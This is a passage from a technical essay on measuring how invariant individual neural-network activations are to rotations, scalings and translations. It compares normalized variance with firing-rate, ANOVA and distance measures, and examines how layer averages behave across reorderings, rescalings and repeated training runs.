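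Dividing by SV removes the scale but makes the score depend on how varied the images are. In the 2019 paper, V averaged 0.59 over the whole of a SimpleConv network trained on rotated digits. When Quiroga and colleagues calculated V separately for each digit and averaged the results, it rose to 0.92. Images of the same digit resemble one another more than images of different digits do, so the denominator shrinks. A low NV on a varied set of images may therefore partly reflect the variety of the images. Comparing two networks by NV requires using the same transformations and the same probe inputs for both.

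The ratio is undefined when SV is zero, so Quiroga and colleagues use two conventions. If TV is also zero, the activation never changes. They call it dead and set NV to 1 "as a compromise". A constant activation is perfectly invariant by the formal definition, but giving it a score of 0 would reward a network for having useless units. If SV is zero and TV is not, they set NV to infinity. This can happen at the edge of a feature map when every image in the dataset has a black border. The activation is the same for all the original images, but shifting a digit toward the edge changes it.

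### Firing rates

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a different ratio, based on how often a unit "fires", meaning that its activation exceeds a threshold. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit fires on 1% of random inputs (the global rate, G). They then slightly transform the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and record the share of transformed versions on which it still fires (the local rate, L). The score is L/G, so a unit that fires on 30% of the transformed versions scores 0.30/0.01 = 30. The maximum is 100, and higher scores mean more invariance, the reverse of NV.

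Low activations can also signal that a feature is present, so Goodfellow and colleagues flip a unit's sign when that improves its score. To score a whole network, they average only the highest-scoring units in the deepest layer, such as the top 20%. They reason that a good network might use some units to represent what an object is and others to represent its angle, and an average over all units would penalize the network for the units that represent angle.

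They tested the measure on striped patterns and on video. For video, the transformed versions of an image patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In a convolutional network with two hidden layers, the score for movement in the video rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. They took these increases as evidence that the measure works, because parts of the network were designed to tolerate small shifts.

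Quiroga and colleagues found that the firing-rate measure performed badly on their own networks, but their version differs from the original. Their formula calculates the local rate over all images instead of only those that activate the unit strongly. The change matters, as two units that output either 0 or 1 can show:

| | Image 1, upright | Image 1, rotated | Image 2, upright | Image 2, rotated | Original score | Revised score | NV |
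|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A is perfectly invariant and unit B is not. Both fire on half of the upright images, so G is 0.5. The original method uses only image 1. Unit A fires on both orientations of that image and unit B on only one, so unit A scores higher. The revised formula also includes image 2. Across both images, each unit fires on half of the versions, so both score 1. If their program follows the printed formula, its poor results are little evidence about the original measure. They also estimated each threshold from a normal distribution to avoid storing every value.

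They prove that activation functions such as ReLU and ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, never increase the variance of an activation, and they object that the firing-rate measure does not fit this pattern. But the proof applies to TV and SV separately, not to their ratio. Subtracting 4 from every number in the first example gives the rows (−3, −2, −1) and (1, 2, 3), with NV still at 0.125. ReLU then turns the first row into zeros, which lowers TV to 0.5 and SV to 2.33, so NV rises to 0.21. In the 2019 experiments, V in the simple network was always higher after an activation function than before it.

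### Significance tests and distances

Quiroga and colleagues also tried analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard test of whether several groups have the same mean. Each transformation is a group, and the hypothesis is that all groups have the same mean activation. The measure is 1 if the test rejects this hypothesis and 0 otherwise. In SimpleConv, the test rejected it for almost every activation, even after a correction for the large number of tests.

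The formula explains why. With n images, the test statistic is

F = n × (variance of the column means) / SV.

In the first example the column means are 3, 4 and 5, with a variance of 1, so F = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, which is far too small to reject the hypothesis that the means are equal. With the same variances and 10,000 images, F would be 1,250. Given enough images, the test detects even a trivial dependence on the transformation, whereas NV estimates how large the dependence is. ANOVA can also miss a large dependence. Unit B fires on half of the upright images and half of the rotated ones, so its column means are equal, F is zero, and the test can't detect that rotation reverses its response to each image.

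The last alternative, *Normalized Distance*, replaces variances with average distances. Variance describes how far values lie from their mean, which is a poor summary when an activation is high for some classes of object and near zero for the rest. Normalized Distance averages the distance between all pairs of values in each row, does the same for each column, and divides the row average by the column average. Researchers can choose a distance that suits the layer, including one that compares entire feature maps.

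For squared distances, the new measure is almost the same as NV. The mean squared difference over all pairs in a list of r values, including each value paired with itself, is twice the variance computed with r in the denominator. NV uses r − 1, so the two measures differ unless there are as many images as transformations. In the first example, the Normalized Distance is 0.167 and NV is 0.125, but with 25 transformations and 10,000 images they differ by only 4%.

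Other distances take more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. Quiroga and colleagues therefore compare only values in the same batch of images. For a network with 10 million activations, a batch of 512 images takes about 20 gigabytes of memory. They recommend NV as the most efficient of their measures and use it for nearly all their experiments.

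A similar ratio can describe many units at once. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) treats a network's whole representation of an image as one list of numbers. It divides the average distance between two transformed versions of the same object by the average distance between any two samples, estimating each from 10,000 pairs. Reordering the units does not change these distances, so the method avoids the matching problem. But it does not score units individually, so it cannot show which activations are invariant.

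### Testing the score with data augmentation

We don't know the true invariance of any activation, so we can't check NV against it. Quiroga and colleagues instead used *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of images to the training data. Networks trained without rotated images do badly on rotated images, and augmentation restores most of the lost accuracy. An invariance measure should therefore rate augmented networks as more invariant.

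In 2019 they trained four types of convolutional network on each dataset, once with random rotations and once without. They then averaged V over each whole network:

| Network | MNIST, with rotations | MNIST, without | CIFAR10, with rotations | CIFAR10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvolutional | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SimpleConv | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
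| VGG | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Training with rotations lowered V in all eight comparisons. The differences on CIFAR10 are large, but the difference for ResNet on MNIST is only 0.04. Each number comes from a single network, so that difference could be due to the random seed.

In more demanding experiments in 2023, Quiroga and colleagues trained SimpleConv networks with increasingly complex sets of rotations, scalings or translations, starting with no transformations, and measured every network on the most complex set. NV fell as augmentation increased, mostly in the fully connected layers, with some change in the last convolutional layers. Their version of the firing-rate measure did not follow this pattern and often indicated that augmented networks were less invariant.

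This is reasonable evidence that NV responds to invariance, but accuracy on transformed images reflects only the network's output. Invariance in the hidden layers can differ between networks with identical outputs. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this with representations that include an extra part the classifier ignores. When that part encoded the transformation, the measured invariance on CIFAR10 changed by 0.51 standard deviations for horizontal flips and 1.18 for cropping and resizing, while every prediction stayed the same. The augmentation test is therefore most convincing for the layers near the output, which is also where NV changed most.

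Lin and colleagues found a similar effect of augmentation by comparing the spatial patterns in a layer's feature maps before and after a transformation, rather than scoring units separately. Their equivariance score is high if a linear map links the two sets of patterns, and their invariance score is high only if the patterns also stay aligned. In the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. It also raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, an improvement that NV cannot measure.

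### Choosing images and transformations

NV is estimated from a limited number of images and transformations, so Quiroga and colleagues tested how it changes with both. Their reference was the value from 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations, about 5.3 million entries for each activation. With 24 of each, or 576 entries, the relative error was at most 10.6%. With 385 of each, it was at most 1.5%, which they consider a reasonable compromise. The error always fell when they increased either number.

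An error of 10% would not hide the difference between 0.34 and 0.65 for SimpleConv on CIFAR10. It could hide the difference between 0.70 and 0.74 for ResNet on MNIST, although errors may partly cancel when both networks receive the same images. Using training images instead of test images made no difference to the results on MNIST and CIFAR10.

The choice of transformations also determines which kind of invariance NV measures. The standard sets in the 2023 paper contain 25 rotations around the full circle, 25 scalings by factors between 0.5 and 1.25, and 25 translations of up to 15% of the image. Each set includes the unaltered image. An activation that changes little under translation but a lot under rotation would have a low NV for the translation set and a high NV for the rotation set.

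An activation may also tolerate changes that nobody thought to test. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a method that starts with an image that strongly activates a unit and searches for ways to change the image's representation as much as possible while keeping the unit active. This search can find invariances that a fixed list of rotations and shifts would miss. But the changes it finds are specific to each unit, and averaging and comparing scores requires testing every activation in every network with the same changes, as a fixed list does.

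## What averaging over a layer does

A measure such as NV gives Mutlu's small digit classifier 37,770 scores, one for each activation, most of which have no reliable match in another training run. Quiroga and colleagues draw such scores as a heatmap with one column for each layer, and note that the order of cells within a column is arbitrary. Averaging each column removes that order. The average still varies between runs by chance, and its value depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether to divide TV by SV before or after averaging.

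### The layer average and the symmetries

Suppose a layer has n units and a measure M gives unit i the score mᵢ. The layer average is

A = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n.

Reordering the units leaves A unchanged. If a reordering π puts the old unit π(i) at index i, then

m′ᵢ = m_π(i), because M uses only the unit's own activations, which move with it;

A′ = (m_π(1) + … + m_π(n)) / n = A, because the sum has the same terms in another order.

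The proof works for any summary that ignores order, including the median, the maximum and the sorted list of all scores. Permutation symmetry is therefore a reason to summarize a layer, but not to prefer the mean.

Rescaling a unit leaves the layer average unchanged only if the measure is *scale-free*, meaning that multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive number does not change its score. In the two-unit network A, the mean activations over the four inputs are 1.75 and 1.25, so the layer average is 1.5. Multiplying unit 1's activations by ten raises this average to 9.375, while the average share of inputs with a positive activation stays at 0.625.

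NV is scale-free, unlike TV alone. SimpleConv's units cannot be rescaled exactly because ELU curves below zero, but a scale-free measure is still useful for comparing its layers.

Rotation generally changes the layer average, even for a scale-free measure. For example, a layer might have two units with no activation function, h₁ with TV 0 and SV 4 and h₂ with TV 2 and SV 1, that vary independently. Their NVs are 0 and 2, so the layer average is 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Each new unit has a TV of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and an SV of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so both have an NV of 0.4. The layer average drops from 1 to 0.4, although the layer contains the same information.

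Rotation leaves a few averages unchanged. It preserves the total variance of a group of units, so in this example the mean TV is 1 and the mean SV is 2.5 both before and after.

### Why every unit in a layer has the same expected score

In ordinary training, neuron 17 does not tend to score higher than neuron 90 over many runs, because the starting weights of all units in the layer come from the same distribution and the training rule treats all units alike. If it did, comparing scores at a single index might still make sense.

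Networks A and B, which have the same two units in opposite orders, show why. Suppose their weights are randomly generated starting weights, with A and B equally likely. If both train on the same batches, they give the same outputs and errors, and a small change to a unit's weights affects the error equally whatever the unit's index. Each training step therefore changes B's unit 2 exactly as it changes A's unit 1, so B remains a copy of A with the units swapped. Since the two starting points were equally likely, so are the two trained networks.

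Random quantities are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved that training preserves this property in fully connected networks. Their proof covers stochastic gradient descent (the basic method of adjusting weights after each batch) and popular variants such as Adam and RMSprop. It assumes little about the training rule and would hold even for one that increased the errors. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) contains a similar proof and extends it to convolutional networks, if the batches contain the same images.

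Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*, extend the argument to normalization layers, skip connections and transformers. They also point out that the starting weights don't have to be independent. Some initialization schemes make the units' weights orthogonal to one another, which makes the units dependent but still treats them all alike.

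If the units in a layer are exchangeable, their scores are too, because the measure applies the same rule to each unit. Every unit in the layer then has the same expected score, μ. When two runs start from independent weights, unit 17 in one run is no more closely related to unit 17 in the other than to unit 90 in the other.

For example, suppose that in every run half of a layer's 128 neurons have an NV of 0.2 and the other half have an NV of 1. The layer average is 0.6 in every run, but neuron 17's score differs between two runs half of the time. Now suppose that data augmentation raises the share of invariant neurons, those with an NV of 0.2, to three quarters. The layer average falls to 0.4. A researcher who compared only neuron 17 in one run without augmentation and one run with it would see an improvement with probability 3/8, no change with probability 1/2 and a deterioration with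 probability 1/8.

Layers have no such symmetry. In Mutlu's classifier, a unit in the second convolutional layer has 288 incoming weights and a neuron in the fully connected layer has 3,136, so they cannot be swapped. Layers of the same width cannot normally be swapped either, because one processes the other's output. The expected score can therefore differ between layers for reasons that recur in every run. The layer average is an unbiased estimate of this expected score, since its mean over many runs is μ.

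### Where units are not interchangeable

Positions within a feature map are not exchangeable, so the expected score at a corner may differ from that at the center. Yi and colleagues' argument for convolutional layers applies to whole channels, so a researcher could average over channels separately at each position and compare the resulting maps between runs. This would keep spatial detail that a single layer average discards.

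The output neurons are not exchangeable either, so the neuron for seven can have a different expected score from the neuron for one. Comparing it with the same neuron in another run is also valid. Tsuchida and colleagues make the same exception for the network's inputs.

Exchangeability also depends on random starting weights. If two runs begin from the same weights, as in Mutlu's pairs, neuron 17 starts the same in both, and its index may still carry some information. Kwok and colleagues' experiments show how quickly that information can become unreliable. Some designs break the symmetry between units, for instance by giving them different fixed connection patterns, and an index can then have a lasting meaning.

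Attention heads are an intermediate case. Whole heads can be swapped, and so can the output dimensions within a head, but two dimensions of the same head may be more closely related than dimensions of different heads. All dimensions have the same expected score, but the correlation between two scores depends on the pair.

### How much the average varies between runs

Let s² be the variance of a unit's score across runs, and let r be the correlation across runs between the scores of two units in the same layer. If the units are exchangeable, s² is the same for every unit and r is the same for every pair. The variance of the sum m₁ + … + mₙ consists of n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives

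Var(A) = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is zero, the standard deviation of the average is s/√n, the familiar result for independent measurements. A positive r means that the scores in a layer tend to be high together in some runs and low together in others. Averaging more units cannot remove this shared variation. For s = 0.4, the standard deviation of the layer average is:

| Units in the layer | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
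|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.040 | 0.089 |

When the units' scores have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.05, the average over 256 units is about as stable as an average over 19 independent units, and making the layer sixteen times wider hardly helps. A correlation this small would be almost invisible in a plot of one unit's score against another's, yet it makes the spread of the average nearly four times what it would be if the 256 units were independent.

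An infinite sequence of exchangeable quantities behaves as if, in each run, a random value affecting the whole layer were drawn first and the units were then drawn independently given that value. The average over an infinitely wide layer therefore converges, but possibly to a different number in each run. Tsuchida and colleagues call this the "ergodic problem". For their experiments, they assumed that averaging over one network's units gives the same result as averaging one unit over many networks. Their observations of a network with four layers of 3,072 neurons were consistent with this assumption.

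They also found that the choice of optimizer affects how strongly weights depend on one another. Stochastic gradient descent generally kept their measure of this dependence small, while Adam increased it sharply when the small constant it uses to prevent division by zero was set low. They did not measure correlations between units' scores, but r might also depend on such settings.

The correlation can also be slightly negative. If every run learned the same 128 neurons in a random order, the layer average would be the same in every run, and the formula would give r = −1/127. The correlation is negative because a high score at one index leaves one fewer high score for the others. Yi and colleagues leave open whether trained units behave more like these draws without replacement or like independent draws given a shared value.

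#### What theory predicts for wide layers

For random, untrained networks, theory suggests that r shrinks as layers widen. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that neurons within a layer become independent at infinite width and the main departures from this limit grow with L/n, the network's depth divided by its width. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) derives the same scaling for correlations between neurons, and *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also uses L/n to measure these correlations.

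If r equals cL/n for some constant c, the variance of the layer average is approximately (s²/n)(1 + cL). It still falls in proportion to 1/n, but it increases with depth. With c = 1 and s = 0.4, the standard deviation would be about 0.075 in a network with eight layers of 256 units, and widening the layers to 1,024 units would halve it. The true constant depends on the measure and the activation function, so these numbers only illustrate the scaling.

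Training could create correlations that random networks lack. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, study trained networks under mean-field scaling, a choice of output scale and learning rate that lets very wide networks keep learning features. In the infinite-width limit, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from one distribution. At finite width N, layer averages vary between initializations by an amount proportional to 1/√N.

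One of these quantities, the kernel, is the mean over units of the product of a unit's activations on two inputs. The mean TV and the mean SV of a fully connected layer are each a weighted sum of kernel values, so the result applies to both. Bordelon and Pehlevan also found that the variance of the kernel can increase greatly from one layer to the next when the network learns features strongly. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that finite width significantly changed both the average course of training and the variation around it.

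*Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) treats the neurons of a two-layer network as a large system of interacting particles. The distribution of their weights follows a law of large numbers, and the paper derives the full distribution of the remaining fluctuations in the network's output. It assumes new data at each training step, whereas most of the image classifiers discussed here are trained on the same examples many times.

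These theories are encouraging for wide layers, but they don't give the value of r for a particular network and measure, and finding it requires several runs. If the average of a 256-unit layer has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs and s is 0.4, solving the formula for r gives (256 × 0.05²/0.4² − 1)/255, or about 0.012.

A single network is not enough to estimate r, because a value shared by the whole layer shifts all its scores equally without changing their spread. Dividing the standard deviation of one network's scores by √n therefore gives an error bar that is too small whenever r is positive. For s = 0.4, n = 256 and r = 0.05, the error bar would be about 0.024 instead of 0.093.

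#### Counting channels instead of activations

In a convolutional layer, n should be close to the number of channels, not the number of activations. All positions in a feature map use the same filter, so their scores are likely to rise and fall together. Mutlu's second convolutional layer has 64 channels with 196 positions each, or 12,544 activations. If scores within a channel had a correlation of 0.8 and scores in different channels were independent, the layer average would be as stable as the mean of about 80 independent scores. (This assumes the same variance at every position, which is only roughly true.)

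### Dividing before or after averaging

There are two ways to average a ratio such as NV. One is to divide TV by SV for each activation and then average the ratios. The other is to average TV and SV separately and then divide. The results can differ by a factor of ten.

Take one position at the edge of a feature map, with a TV of 0.01 and an SV of 0.001, and one at the center, with a TV of 1 and an SV of 2:

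mean of the ratios = (10 + 0.5)/2 = 5.25

ratio of the means = (0.01 + 1)/(0.001 + 2) ≈ 0.50.

The first result suggests that transforming an image affects the feature map far more than switching to another image does, and the second suggests the opposite. They differ because the ratio of the means is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each activation's SV as its weight. The edge position has an extreme ratio but receives only 0.05% of the weight, because its activation barely varies.

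Quiroga and colleagues average TV and SV over the positions of a feature map before dividing, which gives one NV for each channel. They rejected dividing at each position first because those ratios can vary wildly. They then average the NVs over the layer's channels to get the layer average.

Rescaling is a good reason for this combination. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by a constant multiplies every position in its feature map by the same factor, which cancels in the channel's ratio. The factor would not cancel if TV and SV were first averaged over several channels. Suppose the two pairs of variances in the example belong to two ReLU channels instead of two positions. Multiplying the first channel's activations by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but changes that channel's variances to 100 and 10. The ratio of the means rises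 from 0.50 to 101/12 (about 8.4), while the mean of the ratios stays at 5.25.

For layers that can be rotated, the argument supports averaging first and then taking the ratio. In the rotation example above, the mean of the ratios fell from 1 to 0.4, but the ratio of the means was 1/2.5 = 0.4 both before and after the rotation.

| Layer summary | Reordering units | Rescaling single units | Rotating the layer |
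|---|---|---|---|
| Mean TV | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Mean of the units' NVs | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Mean TV divided by mean SV | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Mean share of inputs above zero | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

Averaging the NVs of individual units is a sensible default for ReLU neurons and channels. Dividing the mean TV by the mean SV suits a language model's residual stream better, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rescaling the whole stream by one factor doesn't change this ratio, because the factor cancels.

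### Weights, dead units and infinite scores

Within a convolutional layer, averaging scores over all activations at once gives the same result as averaging over each feature map and then over channels, because the maps are all the same size. The two means can differ for layers that combine maps of different sizes, and for ratios, where it matters whether the division comes before or after the averaging.

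Weighting matters much more when one number describes a whole network. Suppose the four layers of Mutlu's classifier had layer averages of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging over all activations would give 0.83, because two thirds of them are in the first layer. Averaging over units, with each channel or neuron counting once, would give 0.54, and averaging over layers would give 0.55. Reporting all four numbers as a layer profile avoids having to choose a weighting.

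Infinite scores are a more serious problem, because a single one makes the mean infinite. NV can produce them at the edges of feature maps. Averaging over positions before dividing usually solves this, because other positions in the same map have a positive SV. It does not help with a fully connected neuron, which has only one position.

Very large finite scores also distort the mean. One neuron with an NV of 1,000 in a layer of 256 adds about 3.9 to the layer average. If such neurons appear in some runs but not in others, s becomes very large and the average is unstable even when r is zero. Dropping infinite scores does not solve this problem, and it changes which units the average covers, so a researcher who drops them should report how many there were.

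Another remedy is to convert each NV to TV/(TV + SV), which runs from 0 to 1 and turns an infinite NV into 1. The conversion also changes the average. The NVs of 10 and 0.5 become 0.91 and 0.33, and their mean of 0.62 converts back to an NV of 1.64, compared with the original mean of 5.25.

Dead units cause a subtler distortion. Quiroga and colleagues give them an NV of 1, so if the other units average 0.4, the layer average is 0.46 with 10% dead units and 0.58 with 30%. Two networks could therefore differ by 0.12 even though their working units are equally invariant. Dividing the mean TV by the mean SV avoids this effect because dead units contribute zero to both.

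### The median, the maximum and the top share

Taking the median instead of the mean limits the influence of extreme scores. For the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9, the mean is 2 and the median is 0.3. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the layer's scores are infinite.

The median can be less stable than the mean when a layer contains two distinct groups of units. If 51% of the units score 0.1 and 49% score 1, the median is 0.1. If the shares are reversed in another training run, the median jumps to 1, while the mean moves only from 0.541 to 0.559.

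Quiroga and colleagues considered the minimum and maximum as ways to combine the variances within a feature map. Feature maps are usually sparse, with many positions that respond little, so the minimum would greatly underestimate the map's variance. The maximum might overestimate it. They also considered the sum, which gives the same NV as the mean but makes TV and SV depend on the size of the map.

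The maximum also tends to grow with the number of units. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. This effect cancels when two networks have the same architecture, but it distorts comparisons between layers of different widths.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) raises a related concern about the finding that GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. The test for universality subtracts the best correlation with rotated neurons from the best correlation with real neurons. The share could be smaller simply because the best correlation with rotated neurons grows faster with model size.

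Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the top-scoring share p of the units, a compromise between the mean and the maximum. The choice of p can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in one network 20% of the units have a firing-rate score of 80 and the rest have 5, while in another every unit has 30. The first network's average is 80 if p is 0.2 but only 20 if p is 1, while the second's is 30 in both cases.

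Goodfellow and colleagues averaged over all units to study how training settings affect single-layer networks. The highest score was 32.4, while a network trained without constraints on its weights or activations scored 25.9. To study the effect of depth, they averaged over only the top 20% of units. They then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, changing only the starting weights. The mean score increased with depth, and the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance.

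*Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) later used the top 20% at the end of each layer, which turns the summary into a layer profile. Quiroga and colleagues object that Goodfellow and colleagues offered no method for choosing p and no evidence that different groups of units specialize in different transformations. They add that each transformation might need its own value of p.

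Choosing the top-scoring units also selects units whose scores are high by luck. If all units were equally invariant and their scores differed only through normally distributed measurement error, the mean score of the top 20% would be too high by 1.4 standard deviations of that error. The bias is the same for two networks with equally noisy scores, but it can create a false difference if one network's scores are noisier. Selecting the units on one half of the probe inputs and scoring them on the other half would remove the bias.

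## How closely layer averages repeat across training runs

Every unit in a layer has the same expected score, so the layer average estimates that score and should be roughly the same in a new training run. How close it is depends on how strongly the scores within a run rise and fall together, which can be measured only by training the network repeatedly. Quiroga and colleagues tested this by training the same small network 30 times on each of several tasks. Their layer averages hardly varied between runs, but their statistical test does not support that conclusion in the way they suggest.

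### What counts as a stable average

Van der Wal and colleagues define stability as the change in a metric caused by random factors such as the seed, and measure it by the metric's standard deviation across runs. A layer average is stable enough for a particular comparison if this standard deviation is small compared with the difference between the conditions. If the standard deviation is 0.02, for example, one run per condition is probably enough to reveal an increase from 0.4 to 0.6, but not an increase from 0.40 to 0.41.

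Suppose a researcher trains k networks with rotated images and k without, and the layer average has a standard deviation of s_run within each group. The difference between the two group means then has a standard error of

s_run × √(2/k).

Each training run counts as one observation, however many units the layer has, because all the units' scores come from the same starting weights and the same sequence of batches. Comparing a layer's 4,096 scores in one network with the 4,096 in another can show that the two networks differ, but not that the difference comes from their training methods.

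| Runs per condition | Standard error of the difference | Uncertainty in s_run itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 × s_run | about 50% |
| 5 | 0.63 × s_run | about 35% |
| 10 | 0.45 × s_run | about 24% |
| 30 | 0.26 × s_run | about 13% |

The last column assumes that the averages are normally distributed, which occasional failed runs would violate. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs as outliers if their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They found two, both among the ten runs of their largest model, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. This rule can't flag any run in a group of only five, because no value in a group that small can be more than two standard deviations from the group's mean. A researcher who picked three of the largest model's ten runs at random would miss both outliers 47% of the time.

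*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) quantifies the criterion by dividing the variance of a benchmark score into shares due to the autoencoder variant, the training seed, and the point in training when the snapshot is taken. The larger the variant's share, the better the benchmark distinguishes between variants. The same variant scored best with all three seeds on only nine of 34 metrics. Three seeds are the minimum for this calculation, and the shares are imprecise. The same calculation would work for layer averages.

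Even a small spread across seeds can obscure the difference between conditions whose scores are close together. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares convolutional networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each of several learning rules. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, the scores had standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.006 across seeds. Untrained networks scored 0.031 higher in V1 than networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, so seed noise cannot explain that difference. In IT, a later visual area, the standard deviations were smaller, at 0.0005 to 0.002, but most of the conditions' ranges overlapped.

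The choice of test images added much more uncertainty in IT than the seeds did. Repeating a measurement on new inputs is therefore a separate check from repeating the training. For example, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) measures each language model on five separate sets of 10,000 text sequences. This shows how much a layer profile depends on the choice of text, but not how much it would change if the model were trained again.

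### Thirty runs of one small network

Quiroga and colleagues trained SimpleConv on rotated, scaled or translated images from MNIST and CIFAR10. For each of the six combinations of dataset and transformation, they trained 30 networks starting from different random weights, 180 in all. They trained every network until it converged and checked that SimpleConv reached at least 95% accuracy on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR10. They then calculated NV on the standard test images, using the same kind of transformation as in training, and averaged it over each layer.

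Quiroga and colleagues plotted all 30 layer profiles for each combination on top of one another, with the mean and standard deviation at every layer. The profiles within a combination varied very little, with very low standard deviations in most cases. Changing the dataset or the kind of transformation changed the pattern. They conclude that the pattern depends mostly on the architecture, dataset and transformation, and hardly at all on the particular weights.

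This is good evidence that NV averages repeat across runs of this network. The differences between the six combinations are harder to interpret, because several things changed at once. The MNIST networks had half as many filters and features in every layer as the CIFAR10 networks. The probe images also changed with the dataset, and NV depends on how varied those images are. Switching from rotation to translation changed both what the networks learned and what NV measured. The profiles differ by more than seed noise, but the measurement may account for part of the difference.

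Researchers will more often want to compare two training methods on the same probe inputs. Quiroga and colleagues did this in their augmentation experiments, measuring every network on the same complex set of transformations, but they report no repeated runs of those experiments. If the seed matters as little there as in the 30-run experiment, it probably doesn't explain the clear drop in NV in the fully connected layers.

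Judging smaller differences would require the exact standard deviations, which Quiroga and colleagues show only as bars in a plot. The experiment also doesn't show whether the 2019 difference of 0.04 for ResNet on MNIST was real, because all 180 networks were SimpleConv, and ResNet's layer averages may vary more or less between runs than SimpleConv's.

### What the Anderson–Darling test shows

To back up the plots, Quiroga and colleagues applied a k-sample Anderson–Darling test to each layer. This tests whether several groups of numbers could all have come from one distribution. Here, each group is one network's scores in that layer.

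Suppose each network has n scores. Let Fᵢ(x) be the share of network i's scores that are no higher than x, and H(x) the same share for all the networks pooled together. The test statistic is approximately

A² = Σᵢ n × average of [Fᵢ(x) − H(x)]² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))],

where the average runs over the pooled scores x. If the scores are independent and all 30 networks share one distribution, A² is about 29 on average and exceeds roughly 44 only 0.1% of the time.

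The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that all the networks share one distribution. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the distributions differ. Quiroga and colleagues state this null hypothesis correctly, but they write that a higher p-value indicates that the distributions differ. They found only a few p-values above 0.1% and took this as evidence that the networks agree. On the usual interpretation, p-values this small are strong evidence that in almost every layer at least one network differs in distribution from the rest.

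The paper may have reported one minus the usual p-value, although it doesn't mention doing so. That would do little to explain the results, because the usual p-values would then be above 99.9% in most layers, and independent samples from a single distribution would almost never agree so well.

Even if the test correctly rejects sameness, the layer averages may still be stable. The number of scores, n, multiplies every term of A², so a layer with enough units will reveal even a trivial difference. Suppose the scores within each network are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the networks' means differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.03:

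| Scores per network | Typical A² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | no clear difference |
| 1,000 | 107 | p far below 0.1% |

The networks differ by the same amount in both rows, and that amount would be negligible compared with a difference of 0.3 between two training methods. The ANOVA measure had the same weakness, because it rejected invariance for almost every activation.

The null hypothesis is also stricter than stability requires. If the scores in a layer have even a slight positive correlation across runs, each run has a slightly different distribution, and the hypothesis is false. Scores at neighboring positions of a feature map are not independent, so a test that treated them as independent would produce p-values that are too small.

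A more suitable analysis would reduce each run to its layer average and report the standard deviation of the 30 averages. To argue that the runs are practically the same, a researcher would decide in advance how large a difference matters and then check that the spread is well below it. The plots are closer to this analysis than the test is, so they are better evidence of stability.

### Before and during training

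Quiroga and colleagues also calculated NV for 30 untrained SimpleConv networks with different random weights, and these profiles did not differ much from one another either. This fits the theory for random networks, where averages over wide layers should vary little. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the networks learned anything, since untrained networks agree too.

Untrained networks do not agree on every measure. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a geometric measure called ray coverage, the percentage of pairs of same-class images that pass a certain test. It describes a whole network and is not a layer average, but the contrast with NV is striking:

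| MNIST network | Untrained | Trained, 5 seeds | Trained, 3 optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13–99.96% | 88.8–89.0% | 89.0–93.0% |
| Convolutional | 24–95% | 96.7–97.0% | 96.8–99.4% |

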